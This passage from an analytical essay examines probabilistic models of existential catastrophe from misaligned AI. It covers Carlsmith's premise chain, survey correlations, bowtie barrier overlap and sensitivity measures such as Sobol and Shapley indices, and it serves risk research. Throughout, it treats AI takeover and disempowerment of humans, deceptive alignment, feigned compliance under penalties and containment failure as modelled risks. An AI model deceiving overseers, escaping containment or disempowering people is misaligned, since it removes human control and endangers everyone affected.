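The MTAIR modellers raised a similar objection. Humanity has never met earlier threats by following a clear path to complete security, and a model that requires one probably rules out muddling through. They also warned of "sleepwalk bias", the assumption that other people won't react to an approaching disaster. A warning often takes the form "this will happen unless somebody acts", and readers who treat it as a forecast overlook the possibility that somebody will act. Against this, they noted Soares's point that many groups may build dangerous AI and any one of them could cause the catastrophe. They concluded that modellers should be uncertain about the framing itself and suggested building a model of each kind and comparing them, though they had built only the one based on Carlsmith.

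Much of the dispute about shape is therefore about whether people react to warnings. Soares pointed to the coronavirus pandemic, which he called a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban risky virus research. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reaction to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He could imagine research bans and threats of war if an AI tried to kill everyone and killed 50 million people before it was stopped. Soares accepted that such an event might change minds, but doubted that it would happen, because few systems would be capable enough to do that much damage yet too weak to kill everyone.

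These historical cases are too few and too different to settle which framing is better, but they show that the choice depends on whether there are early failures and whether people respond to them. If people usually respond, later steps can make up for earlier mistakes, and Carlsmith's chain is the better approximation. Otherwise, a single mistake can be enough to cause a catastrophe.

People who accept a chain of premises can also disagree about which steps belong in it. Participants in the workshop on the 2023 model thought a trillion dollars of damage was an awkward intermediate step, since an AI could take over through manipulation and legal purchases without first causing an obvious disaster. Several wanted to split the alignment premise in two, separating the chance that somebody builds a misaligned system from the difficulty of building an aligned one. Both could be high at once. Careful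 developers might then have aligned systems to defend against a reckless competitor's, and a forecaster who assigns probabilities to Carlsmith's later premises has to average over worlds with and without that help.

### When alignment is an output

All of these models treat alignment as an input that the forecaster chooses. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) instead treats it as an outcome of the model. The paper models competing families of AI systems that copy themselves, vary, and depend to some extent on people. A self-directed system uses all its resources to replicate, while an aligned one uses some of them to help humans. Natural selection would therefore eliminate helping unless it brought some compensating benefit.

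AI systems in one family share software and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable many at once. If people prefer to restore the systems that helped them, a family with some aligned members recovers better from such faults and may grow faster in the long run. This works only if people can tell helpful systems from the rest and the systems still need people to restore them.

Lo and Zhao found a threshold for each condition when restoration is the only help people give. If people's accuracy in choosing which systems to restore is below a minimum, selection favours no alignment at all, even if AI can't restore itself. If AI's capacity to restore itself is above a maximum, relative to what people can provide, selection favours no alignment even if people choose perfectly. The difficulty comes from needing both accurate choices and AI that depends on people for restoration.

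Thresholds like these can make a test that varies one input at a time misleading. If people choose too inaccurately, making AI more dependent on them does nothing for alignment, so the test would rank dependence as irrelevant, even though the same change could decide whether alignment survives when people choose accurately. Lo and Zhao also found that weak penalties for bad behaviour fail to discourage self-direction, while very strong ones can make evasion or the appearance of compliance more rewarding than real alignment. A test that compared only a low penalty with a high one could miss the useful range between them.

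In the model, humans can also decline while selection still favours some helpful behaviour. A smaller human population is less able to restore helpful systems, which weakens alignment further. If AI can't restore itself, a human decline hurts AI too. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, this dependence prevents AI from driving the human population to zero, even when it doesn't produce enough alignment for people to thrive. A chain of steps with fixed probabilities can't represent this kind of feedback.

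The results are conditions derived from assumed rules of reproduction, so they don't establish that real AI systems will evolve this way. But they show that there may be no single answer to how much alignment difficulty matters when what it measures depends on everything else in the model.

### Waiting for data

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, which would put off ranking assumptions until data can constrain the models, recommends comparing the pathways behind two estimates before comparing the estimates. It also separates a civilisation-scale catastrophe from a permanent loss:

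P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without such a catastrophe)

Q is the chance that humanity avoids every permanent outcome after a catastrophe, whether extinction, irreversible collapse or lasting disempowerment. Lasting disempowerment includes a gradual loss of human control without any acute disaster. Carlsmith requires a trillion dollars of damage, which would exclude some of those cases, and we could not learn how much they matter by testing his inputs.

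The terms also can't be varied independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, with eight percentage points from which humanity would recover and two from which it wouldn't. Q is then 80%, and the risk of permanent loss by this route is 2%. A new safeguard prevents five of the recoverable points and half a point of the others. Q falls to 67%, which looks like worse resilience, but the risk has fallen to 1.5%. A test that lowered Q to 67% but held the chance of catastrophe at 10% would show the risk rising to 3.3%.

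The paper suggests first measuring narrower things: how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, how often they then manage to intervene, and how well essential services recover from a specified disruption. Waiting for such data is sound advice for anyone who wants to rank real-world risks, though it would rule out nearly every ranking published so far. The data would narrow the ranges but would not settle how the model should be structured. The same measured success rate for interventions could inform Carlsmith's disempowerment premise or represent one of several necessary safeguards in another model, and improving that rate would lower the total risk far more in the first model than in the second.

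## Whether the assumptions vary together

Most of the simulations behind these rankings draw each input separately, so a low draw for alignment difficulty doesn't make a low draw for disempowerment more likely. Treating the inputs as independent is convenient but probably wrong, because people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the others, and one fact about the world can affect several steps. For example, if AI systems turn out to be good at hiding their intentions, they will be harder to align and to contain.

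Conditional probabilities account for some of the dependence between assumptions. A forecaster who estimates the chance of disempowerment on the assumption that alignment proved hard should already have allowed for the connection between the two. Dependence remains a problem when the probabilities are themselves uncertain, or when a model combines answers from different people. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the 2023 article on MTAIR's quantitative model, relies on the rule E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y). Drawing the two probabilities independently sets the covariance to zero. If people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the next, the covariance is actually positive, and independent draws make the mean risk too low.

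### Two forecasters who disagree about everything

A reader of Bates's essay used two imaginary forecasters to show how large the effect could be. Aida assigns a 10% probability to each of six steps, so her total risk is one in a million. Bjorn assigns 99% to each, for a total of about 94%. Somebody who trusts them equally and averages their totals gets 47%.

Mixing their answers, by drawing each step's answer independently from Aida or Bjorn, gives an average risk of only about 2.6%, because the mean answer at each step is 54.5% and 0.545⁶ is 0.026. Only one simulated forecast in 64 takes all six answers from Bjorn, and a single answer from Aida brings the risk below 10%. Over the first two steps alone, mixing gives the product of the means, 0.297, and leaves out the covariance of 0.198, so it falls short of the true mean of 0.495.

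The reader argued that two people who differ this much probably see the world differently, and that anyone who saw Bjorn proved wrong about the first step should trust him less about the rest. By the same reasoning, if the first step comes true, Bjorn looks about ten times as credible as Aida, and the probability of the second step rises from 54.5% to 91%. If each later step also comes true, the probability is 98% for the third and about 99% for each of the last three. Multiplying the six probabilities, starting with 54.5% for the first step, gives 47% again. Mixed-respondent sampling uses 54.5% for every step, without adjusting for the outcomes of earlier steps.

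Mixing would be reasonable if Aida and Bjorn had separate evidence about each step and each was likely to be right about some steps. The reader thought the truth was somewhere in between, so it matters how strongly real respondents' answers are correlated.

### The check on Bates's survey

Another reader suggested comparing the mixed forecasts with the products of each respondent's own answers. If people's answers to different questions were unrelated, the two sets would look much the same. Bates ran the comparison:

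| | Answers mixed across respondents | Each respondent's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.6% | About 17.3% |

Bates concluded that ignoring correlation might roughly halve the result, but did not think this mattered much when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more. That is a fair defence of the claim that many forecasts are low, since 2.3% is still low.

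It is less convincing for the arithmetic mean, which is the better guide to the probability of catastrophe. Bates also multiplied the mean answers to the six questions and got 9.7%, almost exactly what independent draws should produce. The remaining 7.6 percentage points of the 17.3% arithmetic mean, or 44% of it, would then come from answers that vary together. Some of the gap may be due to missing data, because a few respondents skipped questions. If the spreadsheet left skipped answers out of the multiplication, the effect was the same as counting each one as 100%.

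Bates's main defence was a table of correlations between the answers. It showed more statistically significant correlations than chance would produce, and more positive ones than negative, but most involved the question about alignment. Bates argued that the method still works if one or two steps duplicate others, as the shorter four-step model had suggested.

With 42 respondents, though, a correlation has to be above about 0.3 to count as significant, and six questions make fifteen pairs. Many correlations too weak to show up individually could have a large combined effect. To a first approximation, the mean of the respondents' own products exceeds the product of the means by this factor:

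1 + sum over all pairs of (correlation × relative spread of one answer × relative spread of the other)

The relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If every correlation were 0.2 and every relative spread were 50%, the factor would be 1.75, close to the 1.8 in the survey. These inputs are only illustrative, and the relative spread of answers about incentives was much lower than 50%.

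Very low answers also came from the same people more often than chance would suggest. In reply to a different objection, Bates reported that five respondents gave one probability below 10%, two gave two, two gave three and one gave four. That makes 19 low answers from ten people. If the low answers had been scattered at random, they would have come from about 16 people, and usually nobody would have given three or more. Mixing respondents' answers therefore spreads the low ones over more forecasts. About three-quarters of respondents gave no answer below 10%, but at most about 62% of mixed forecasts would contain none.

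So the low forecasts hold up better under this check than the ranking of assumptions does. Bates identified containment and alignment as the leading candidates by comparing simulated worlds in which the answers were independent. If answers about alignment are also evidence about other steps, learning them would change a forecast more than that comparison shows. Bates did not repeat the comparison with each respondent's answers kept together.

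### Direct answers and products

Keeping each person's answers together doesn't remove Carlsmith's worry that people may not fully account for the earlier steps. Bates also asked respondents directly for their overall probability. The average was 23.2%, which Bates took as a sign of consistency because it was close to the 18.7% obtained by multiplying the average answers. But if each respondent's answers are multiplied first, and the products are then averaged in the same way as the direct answers, the result is only 2.3%. A few very low products can lower this average a lot, so the tenfold gap between 2.3% and 23.2% probably exaggerates how inconsistent a typical respondent was.

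The superforecasters' results point in the same direction, with a product of medians of 0.2% and a direct answer of 1%. Part of the difference may come from multiplying medians that belong to different people. Another possible cause is that forecasters did not adequately assume the earlier premises or account for correlations. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* describes a new survey question that warned forecasters about this, then asked whether the product of their own answers differed from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

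### A narrow interval with wide parts

The 2026 bowtie model's 90% interval for losing control spans only 3.1 percentage points when every input varies, but moving just the six starting likelihoods together produced a span of 9.7 points.

The test differs from the simulation in two ways: it moves the likelihoods together, and it takes them to the very ends of their ranges. Recalculating from the published inputs, with the barriers held at their central values, separates the two effects:

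| What varies | How it varies | Span in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | Independently, middle 90% of runs | 3.1 (reported) |
| Six starting likelihoods | Independently, middle 90% | About 2.8 |
| Six starting likelihoods | Together, middle 90% | About 6.7 |
| Six starting likelihoods | Together, from end to end | 9.7 (reported) |

Moving together adds 3.9 points and using the extreme values adds another 3, so joint movement accounts for a little over half of the extra width. (The same calculation gives about 3.7 points for all inputs drawn independently, somewhat wider than the published interval.)

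Assuming that the inputs move together perfectly is also extreme, but independence is hard to defend here because the justifications for five of the six starting likelihoods draw on Carlsmith's report. If his estimates are too high or too low, several of the model's inputs are likely to be wrong in the same direction, and the narrow interval does not allow for this.

If the starting likelihoods vary together, the interval widens but the mean doesn't change, because the model adds the six routes. But the model multiplies the failure probabilities of barriers on the same route, so the risk itself is higher if those barriers tend to fail together. Dung and Mai give an example with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated, because the other nine techniques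 then add no protection.

If barrier failures in the bowtie model overlapped as much as possible, each route would be only as safe as its most reliable barrier. With the model's central inputs, the risk from deceptive alignment would rise from 2.7% to 9%, and the total risk from 12.4% to about 38%. This total is an upper limit, but it is three times the published estimate without any change to the individual barriers' failure rates.

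Overlap also changes which barriers matter. If failures were independent, lowering the failure rate of corrigibility training from 60% to 50% would cut the risk from deceptive alignment by a sixth. The same improvement would not reduce the risk at all if failures overlapped completely, because alignment techniques, which fail only 45% of the time, would already stop every case that the better training could.

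How much the failures of different safety techniques overlap is unknown. Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capability or developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though with notable differences. Their analysis is theoretical and gives no failure rates to put into a model. They argue that researchers should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the other techniques. A test that varies one barrier at a time and assumes independence would miss the advantage of having unusual weaknesses.

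### Sharing out the credit

When inputs vary together, even a precise sensitivity test needs a rule for dividing the credit. Suppose three premises contribute equally to the uncertainty in the logarithm of the risk, which turns their product into a sum. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment have a correlation of 0.8, and timing is unrelated to either. The table gives the share of the variance that each one explains, under three rules:

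| Input | Learned first | Learned after the other two | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Alignment difficulty | 70% | 8% | 39% |
| Disempowerment | 70% | 8% | 39% |

Alignment difficulty explains over three times as much variation as timing if people learn it first, but much less than timing if they already know the other two. The first column adds up to more than 100% because it counts the shared variation twice. This column corresponds to the first-order Sobol indices that Tadepalli used, which don't double-count variation when inputs are independent.

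Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, say Sobol indices are hard to interpret when inputs are dependent. Shapley effects avoid the double counting by averaging an input's contribution over every order in which people could learn the inputs. The scores add up to 100%, but correlation still affects them. With no correlation, each input in the example would score 33%. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) uses a similar three-input sum to examine whether a total crosses a fixed threshold, which is closer to Bates's division into safe and dangerous worlds. The scores of the two correlated inputs rise with their correlation there too.

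Shapley effects can assign a share of the output's variance to an input that has no effect on the output. If disempowerment were dropped from the sum but stayed correlated with alignment difficulty, it would still receive 16% of the variance. That makes sense for someone choosing which question to ask a forecaster, since an answer about disempowerment would also be evidence about alignment difficulty, but it would mislead someone choosing what to change in the world.

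### A general outlook as the driver

Aida and Bjorn differ in their general outlook, which isn't an input to the model. Anyone who knows how one of them answered any one question, including the one about incentives, can infer that person's answers to all the others, so no single step should be called the driver.

There is some evidence that real experts divide in this way. Field found that the 111 experts surveyed clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Bates also accepted that the mostly positive correlations were some evidence of general optimism or pessimism.

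But a single scale from optimism to pessimism can't explain all the disagreement. General optimism would have lowered all six of the superforecasters' probabilities relative to Carlsmith's, but only the last three were lower. Bates's experts and non-experts also differed mainly on containment. These comparisons are between groups, so they don't show how much a common outlook explains differences within each group.

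### Data that would settle it

The most useful data would be each respondent's full set of answers, before any adjustment. An analyst could then compare the product of each respondent's own answers with products that mix answers from different respondents, measure how much of the variation follows a single scale of optimism, and repeat the comparison of safe and dangerous worlds while keeping each person's answers together. One reader asked Bates for these data, and Bates agreed to share them after making changes to protect respondents who wanted privacy. A public spreadsheet already lists the individual superforecasters' probabilities, but only from before they discussed the questions as a team. With 21 forecasters, an analysis could detect a strong common factor but probably not a modest one.

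Researchers could also design new surveys to measure how answers depend on one another. Carlsmith's premises cover disempowerment only in worlds where alignment is much harder, so the answers don't show what the same forecaster would expect if alignment were easier and a dangerous system escaped anyway. Researchers could ask for both probabilities. They could also ask how respondents would revise their view of containment if they learned that a better-informed group put alignment difficulty at 90%, or at 10%. Someone who would give the same answer in both cases is treating the two inputs as independent, and a modeller could reasonably sample that person's answers separately.

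## How ranges and measures change the ranking

An analyst who has every respondent's full answers still has to choose how far to vary each input and how to measure its importance before ranking the assumptions. Either choice can change which assumption ranks first.

The field has no convention for choosing ranges and measures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a literature review and a workshop with 22 experts, describes the analysis of catastrophic AI risk as still mostly qualitative, with few systematic ways to compare the importance of different scenarios.

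### Three kinds of range

A range for an input can describe how much experts disagree with each other, how unsure one expert is, or how far governments and companies could move the input. These are easy to confuse because each is written as a low number and a high number. Two experts who are each quite certain of different answers can produce a very wide range, while ten experts who all answer 50% because they have no idea produce no range. The amount of disagreement also doesn't show how far governments and companies could move an input, since they may be able to change something that all the experts agree on.

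The table applies each kind of range to three premises in Carlsmith's model. The disagreement ranges run from the lowest to the highest answer given by eight reviewers of his report. The other ranges are invented. Each cell also shows how many percentage points the risk changes across the range, with Carlsmith's other inputs held fixed.

| Premise | Disagreement between reviewers | One forecaster's doubt | What policy could bring about |
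|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | 50–90%, swing 2.6 | 75–85%, swing 0.6 | 30–80%, swing 3.2 |
| Alignment difficulty | 15–80%, swing 8.3 | 25–65%, swing 5.1 | 35–40%, swing 0.6 |
| Disempowerment | 20–95%, swing 9.6 | 30–50%, swing 2.6 | 30–40%, swing 1.3 |

The assumption that ranks first depends on what the ranges represent. Disempowerment ranks first if they represent disagreement, alignment difficulty if they represent this forecaster's own uncertainty, and incentives if they represent how much policy could change. The formula and the central estimates are the same in all three cases.

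Bates ranks Carlsmith's steps by how much people disagree about them, while Carlsmith's range for the total reflects his own uncertainty. Carlsmith's comments suggest he was least sure about alignment difficulty, because he found it much harder to judge how difficult it would be to build a safe system when the alternative is an unsafe one that still looks attractive.

### What the reviewers' estimates show

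Open Philanthropy published the probabilities that 12 reviewers gave for Carlsmith's six premises. Nine reviewers gave a figure for every premise. Of the other three, Soares answered a version with fewer premises, David Wallace left the last premise blank, and an anonymous computer scientist gave no figure for alignment difficulty.

The nine products run from 0.00002% to 44%. (They don't always match the reviewers' own overall estimates. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but he put the risk at 65%.) Taking logarithms turns each product into a sum, which makes it possible to divide the variance in log risk among the premises:

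share of premise i = cov(ln pᵢ, ln P) ÷ var(ln P)

Here pᵢ is a reviewer's answer on premise i, and P is the product of that reviewer's six answers. The shares add up to 100% and keep each reviewer's answers together. The last column instead treats the premises as varying independently, as most of the simulations do. All the shares are calculated from the published estimates.

| Premise | All nine reviewers | Without David Thorstad | Without Thorstad, premises treated as independent |
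|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 0.7% | 20.4% | 14.6% |
| Incentives | 9.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Alignment difficulty | 47.5% | 24.7% | 21.5% |
| Power-seeking failures | 6.2% | 17.2% | 35.7% |
| Disempowerment | 36.3% | 25.2% | 20.6% |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | 10.9% | 3.6% |

Alignment difficulty ranks first by a clear margin when all nine reviewers are included, but Thorstad alone accounts for 77% of the variance in log risk. He gave 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. He wanted a more positive argument that gaining power helps with almost any objective, and he doubted that disempowerment would be permanent.

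The ranking changes without him. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment are practically tied, and timelines rise from almost nothing to a fifth of the variance. If the premises are treated as independent, power-seeking failures come first, largely because one anonymous software engineer gave that premise 10%. Leaving out the engineer as well lowers the premise's share from 36% to 9%.

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment remain the top two premises, with or without Thorstad, as long as each reviewer's answers are kept together. This modestly supports examining those two premises first. Eight or nine reviewers are too few to support a stronger conclusion, especially since the three missing reviewers include Soares, who put the risk above 77%, and the computer scientist, who put it below 0.001%.

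Some of the spread may also come from the wording. Carlsmith warned that his premises were too imprecise for proper forecasting and that people who disagree about one may be interpreting it differently. The reviewers also may not have been trying to be precise. For example, the instructions Aschenbrenner (2021) followed in *Alignment report reviewer questions* allowed short answers.

### The same calculation for the superforecasters

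The superforecasters' individual estimates, made before they discussed the questions, produce a different ranking. Of the 21 forecasters, 19 gave six usable answers. One of the others did not answer every question. The other, who was the most confident that people would keep control, put disempowerment at 0%, which the measure can't include because zero has no logarithm.

| Premise | 19 superforecasters | Without the one with the lowest product |
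|---|---|---|
| Timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty together | 1% | 6% |
| Power-seeking failures | 45% | 21% |
| Disempowerment | 33% | 39% |
| Catastrophe | 21% | 33% |

The forecaster with the lowest product gave 0.001% for power-seeking failures. Removing this forecaster moves that premise from first to third and puts disempowerment first. Alignment difficulty hardly matters in either column, even though it ranked first among Carlsmith's reviewers.

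Disempowerment ranks first or second in both groups, with or without the most extreme person, as long as each person's answers are kept together. This is better evidence for the correctability view than either group provides alone, but it is evidence about where forecasters disagree and doesn't show that people could do much to improve their chances of containing an AI.

The last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, shows this difference most clearly. It accounts for a third of the variance when the most extreme superforecaster is excluded, but Carlsmith regards it as largely a question of ethics. Governments can try to prevent disempowerment, but they can't change how bad it would be by passing a law.

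### When the measure reverses the order

Two analysts who use the same ranges can still rank the inputs in opposite orders. Suppose risk is the product of two independent inputs, X and Y. X has a 50% chance of being 0.2 and a 50% chance of being 0.6. Y has a 90% chance of being 0.9 and a 10% chance of being 0.01.

The risk is 54% or 18%, each with a 45% chance, or 0.6% or 0.2%, each with a 5% chance. The probability-weighted average is about 32%.

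| Question | Measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which input explains more of the variation in risk? | Share of the variance in risk | 65% | 28% |
| Which explains more of the variation in orders of magnitude? | Variance in log risk | 0.30 | 1.82 |
| Which decides whether risk falls below 1%? | Share of the variance in that yes-or-no outcome | 0% | 100% |
| Which produces the larger swing from its lowest to its highest value? | One-at-a-time test, with the other input at its mean | 32 points | 36 points |
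| Which would move the forecast more, on average, if people learned it? | Average change in the expected risk | 16 points | 6 points |

X matters more for the risk itself because it is always uncertain, while Y is high nine times out of ten. But Y accounts for 86% of the variance in log risk because it changes the risk by a factor of 90, while X changes it only by a factor of three.

The right measure depends on its purpose. X is the better research topic for someone who wants the best estimate of the probability of catastrophe. For a regulator who will approve a system if its risk is below 1%, only Y is worth studying, because X can't move the risk across that threshold. The log measure suits someone who wants to explain why one forecaster says one in three and another says one in 500.

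The one-at-a-time test ranks Y slightly ahead because it doesn't account for how unlikely the low value is. It gives a value with a 10% chance the same weight as one with a 50% chance. Although this is reasonable for a stress test, it makes the ranking a poor guide to what people should expect to learn.

The table's shares of the variance in risk are first-order Sobol indices. They leave 7% unexplained, which comes from the interaction between X and Y, since X affects the risk more when Y is high. An analyst who wants one number for each input can use total indices, which include all of an input's interactions and would be 72% for X and 35% for Y. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) notes that total indices don't show the individual interactions.

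Bates's comparison of safe and dangerous worlds would rank Y above X in this example. Every world with a risk below 3% has the low value of Y, and every world above 35% has the high value. X separates the two groups only partly, because it is 0.6 in all the dangerous worlds and in half of the safe ones. The comparison also discards the 45% of worlds where the risk is 18%, which differ from the dangerous ones only in X. Bates left out about two-fifths of the simulated worlds in the same way, so the survey ranking might change under a measure that included them.

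None of these measures identifies the input that people should try to change, since halving either one would halve the average risk.

### Which reviewers count most

The choice between risk and log risk also changes whose opinions affect the result. On the log scale, the gap between a risk of 0.4% and Thorstad's 0.00002% is about twice as wide as the gap between 0.4% and Kokotajlo's 44%. Most people deciding what to do about AI would care far more about the second gap.

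On the ordinary scale, Thorstad is only 0.4 percentage points below the next most sceptical reviewer, and Kokotajlo becomes the outlier, accounting for 55% of the variance in the nine products. The choice between log and ordinary risk therefore determines whether an analyst is mostly explaining Thorstad's low estimate or Kokotajlo's high one.

The ordinary scale is better than the log scale for measuring the probability of catastrophe, for the same reason that the mean is more relevant than the median. The log scale is convenient because it turns a product of probabilities into a sum with one term for each premise. But very small probabilities can dominate the result, and people are probably not good at telling a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance of something that has never happened.

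### Splitting and grouping inputs

Splitting a premise in two can also lower its rank. Participants in the MTAIR workshop wanted to split alignment difficulty into the chance of building a misaligned system and the difficulty of building an aligned one.

The published estimates can't show how the reviewers would have answered the two new questions. But if the two parts shared the premise's variance equally, alignment's 24.7% among the eight reviewers would become two shares of about 12%. Alignment would then fall from a tie for first place to a tie for fourth, behind disempowerment, timelines and power-seeking failures, even though no reviewer had changed their mind about it.

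A test that sets each premise to certainty in turn has the same problem. If Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty were split into two steps of about 63% each, being certain of one step would raise his estimate to only 8.1%. Being certain of disempowerment, still a single step, would raise it to 12.8%, so disempowerment would look like the dominant driver.

The workshop's split might change the total as well as divide the uncertainty between two parts. The two parts are related, since developers are more likely to build misaligned systems if aligned ones are hard to build. Participants also thought the original model was unclear about how detecting misalignment would affect the decision to deploy, so forecasters' answers could change if the new wording made them think about detection separately.

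Neel Nanda, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, wanted to separate out warning shots, the smaller accidents that might alert people before a disaster. A separate premise for them would account for some of the variance now attributed to power-seeking failures, and perhaps some now attributed to disempowerment, because people who have seen serious accidents may be better prepared to stop a larger one.

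Grouping works in the opposite direction. The shares among the eight reviewers can simply be added:

- Alignment difficulty and power-seeking failures together account for 41.9% of the variance. An analyst could call this group "dangerous misalignment gets into the world" and conclude that alignment matters most.
- Power-seeking failures and disempowerment together account for 42.4%. An analyst could call this group "people fail to correct the system" and conclude that correctability matters most.

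Whichever group includes the premise about power-seeking failures ranks first. That premise could reasonably go in either group, because it requires both that a deployed system misbehaves and that people haven't responded adequately to earlier accidents. The dispute between the two views therefore depends partly on how someone groups the premises. The bowtie model's unequal groups raised a similar problem.

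Grouping inputs is legitimate if somebody states the reason. A government deciding whether to fund alignment research, for example, could group all the inputs that the research would affect. *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025), a statistical tutorial, defines Sobol indices for groups of inputs as well as single ones. A group's index can be larger than the sum of its members' first-order indices because it includes the interactions between the members. In the example with X and Y, the separate indices add up to 93%, but the pair accounts for all the variance.

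### Measures that use the whole distribution

*Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), a paper on estimating sensitivity measures, notes that Sobol indices capture only the second-order influence of an input because they are based on variance. Other indices compare whole distributions. Borgonovo's delta, for example, measures how much the distribution of the output changes, on average, when the value of one input becomes known. It is half the average area between the output's distribution curves before and after the input is known, so it is 0 if the input makes no difference.

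Delta is the same for risk and log risk, because switching to a log scale does not change how much probability moves from one outcome to another. In the example, delta is 0.50 for X and 0.18 for Y, because learning X always rules out half of the probability, while learning Y usually rules out only the 10% chance of a very low risk.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (December 2025) used this measure to study a related problem, the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of attack, such as phishing and ransomware. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. They calculated delta for all four factors and found that no single factor was enough to explain the uncertainty in the total.

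They took this to mean that all four factors contribute similarly. The finding doesn't quite support that, since one factor could contribute much more than the others without explaining everything.

Murray and colleagues used a different measure, Shapley values on a log scale, to find which factors account for the change in risk when attackers use AI. The model multiplies its factors together, so each factor's Shapley value is the logarithm of the ratio by which AI changes that factor. Again, no factor stood out across the nine attacks, although the number of attempts was never the largest contributor.

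A factor's contribution to the increase in risk can differ from its contribution to the uncertainty about that increase. If every expert agreed that AI would triple the number of attackers, that factor could account for most of the increase and almost none of the uncertainty. Modelers of misaligned AI rarely make this distinction, so a statement that alignment "drives" risk could mean either.

The source of a range can also affect the ranking, as the cyber models show. Nine human experts gave estimates for one ransomware scenario and revised them after a discussion. To cover more scenarios, Murray and colleagues used language models prompted to act as experts. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected much larger increases in risk than the language models did. The human experts' uncertainty also grew as AI became more capable, while the language models' uncertainty showed no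 clear pattern.

In several scenarios, the language models gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI. This lowered the averages, so some factors appeared to reduce risk when attackers used AI. Murray and colleagues attribute these apparent reductions partly to the change in ranges. An analyst who looked only at the ranking could easily mistake the reductions for a finding about attackers.

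The ranking also depends on how inputs are grouped. The comparison of four factors treats the chance of a successful attack as one input, although it combines several steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Murray and colleagues then analysed those steps separately. If they had put every step into the original comparison, the chance of success would have been split into many small factors alongside three large ones.

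No model of catastrophe from misaligned AI seems to have reported delta indices. Tadepalli's Sobol indices concern whether AI research speeds itself up, which is only one input to such a model. The closest test on containment is in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), a simulation based on an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It ranks inputs by their correlation with whether a simulated incident occurs.

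That ranking applies to a scenario with weak controls, and an input that matters there might matter less with strong ones. The study describes the correlations as a screening measure that doesn't prove causal importance outside the model. A separate test multiplies every coefficient in the study's equations by a random factor between 0.75 and 1.25, then runs the simulation again. The coefficients are also judgements, and changing the inputs alone wouldn't test them.

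Bates's curves are similar to delta but less formal. Bates sorted the worlds into safe and dangerous and looked at how the answers differed, whereas delta measures how the outcomes differ given a particular answer. Calculating delta for the six steps would require only the 5,000 simulated forecasts and the answers behind them. The calculation would include the worlds between safe and dangerous, replace a judgement by eye with a number, and avoid the choice between risk and log risk. The result would still depend on who answered the survey and on how Bates divided catastrophe into steps.

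## Whether forecasters' turning points and later events agree

Forecasters' answers to Carlsmith's premises show where they disagree, but not which future events would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people and AI systems make predictions, has twice asked forecasters that question. Its questions don't follow any one model of catastrophe, so they are a partly independent check on the rankings. A few of the events have now had time to happen.

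### Eleven worried participants and eleven sceptics

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an exercise that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran for the Institute in April and May 2023. They recruited 22 people with opposed views. The eleven concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a forum and talked in pairs by video.

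The discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap.

The study defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than Carlsmith did, as extinction or a collapse of population or the economy lasting at least a million years. Carlsmith's definition would probably include a permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive, but the study's would not. One of the sceptics' main arguments, that killing everybody is very hard, is a weaker reason to doubt Carlsmith's disempowerment premise than to doubt extinction.

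### Which events would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues collected about 250 ideas for events that might shift people's estimates and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all of which resolve by 2030. Participants gave the chance of each event (c) and their estimate of catastrophe if it happened (p₁). From these and the participant's current estimate (p), the researchers calculated the estimate if the event did not happen (p₀). The value of information is then:

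value = c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p)

where D(q, p) = q log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

D measures how much moving from p to q improves a forecaster's expected accuracy, if q is right. The most valuable question would reveal whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and its value is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Dividing a question's value by this maximum gives a percentage that can be compared between people with very different starting estimates. For example, somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% might give an event a 35% chance and expect to move to 28% if it happened or 15.7% if it didn't. Asking whether that event will happen would have about 2% of the maximum value.

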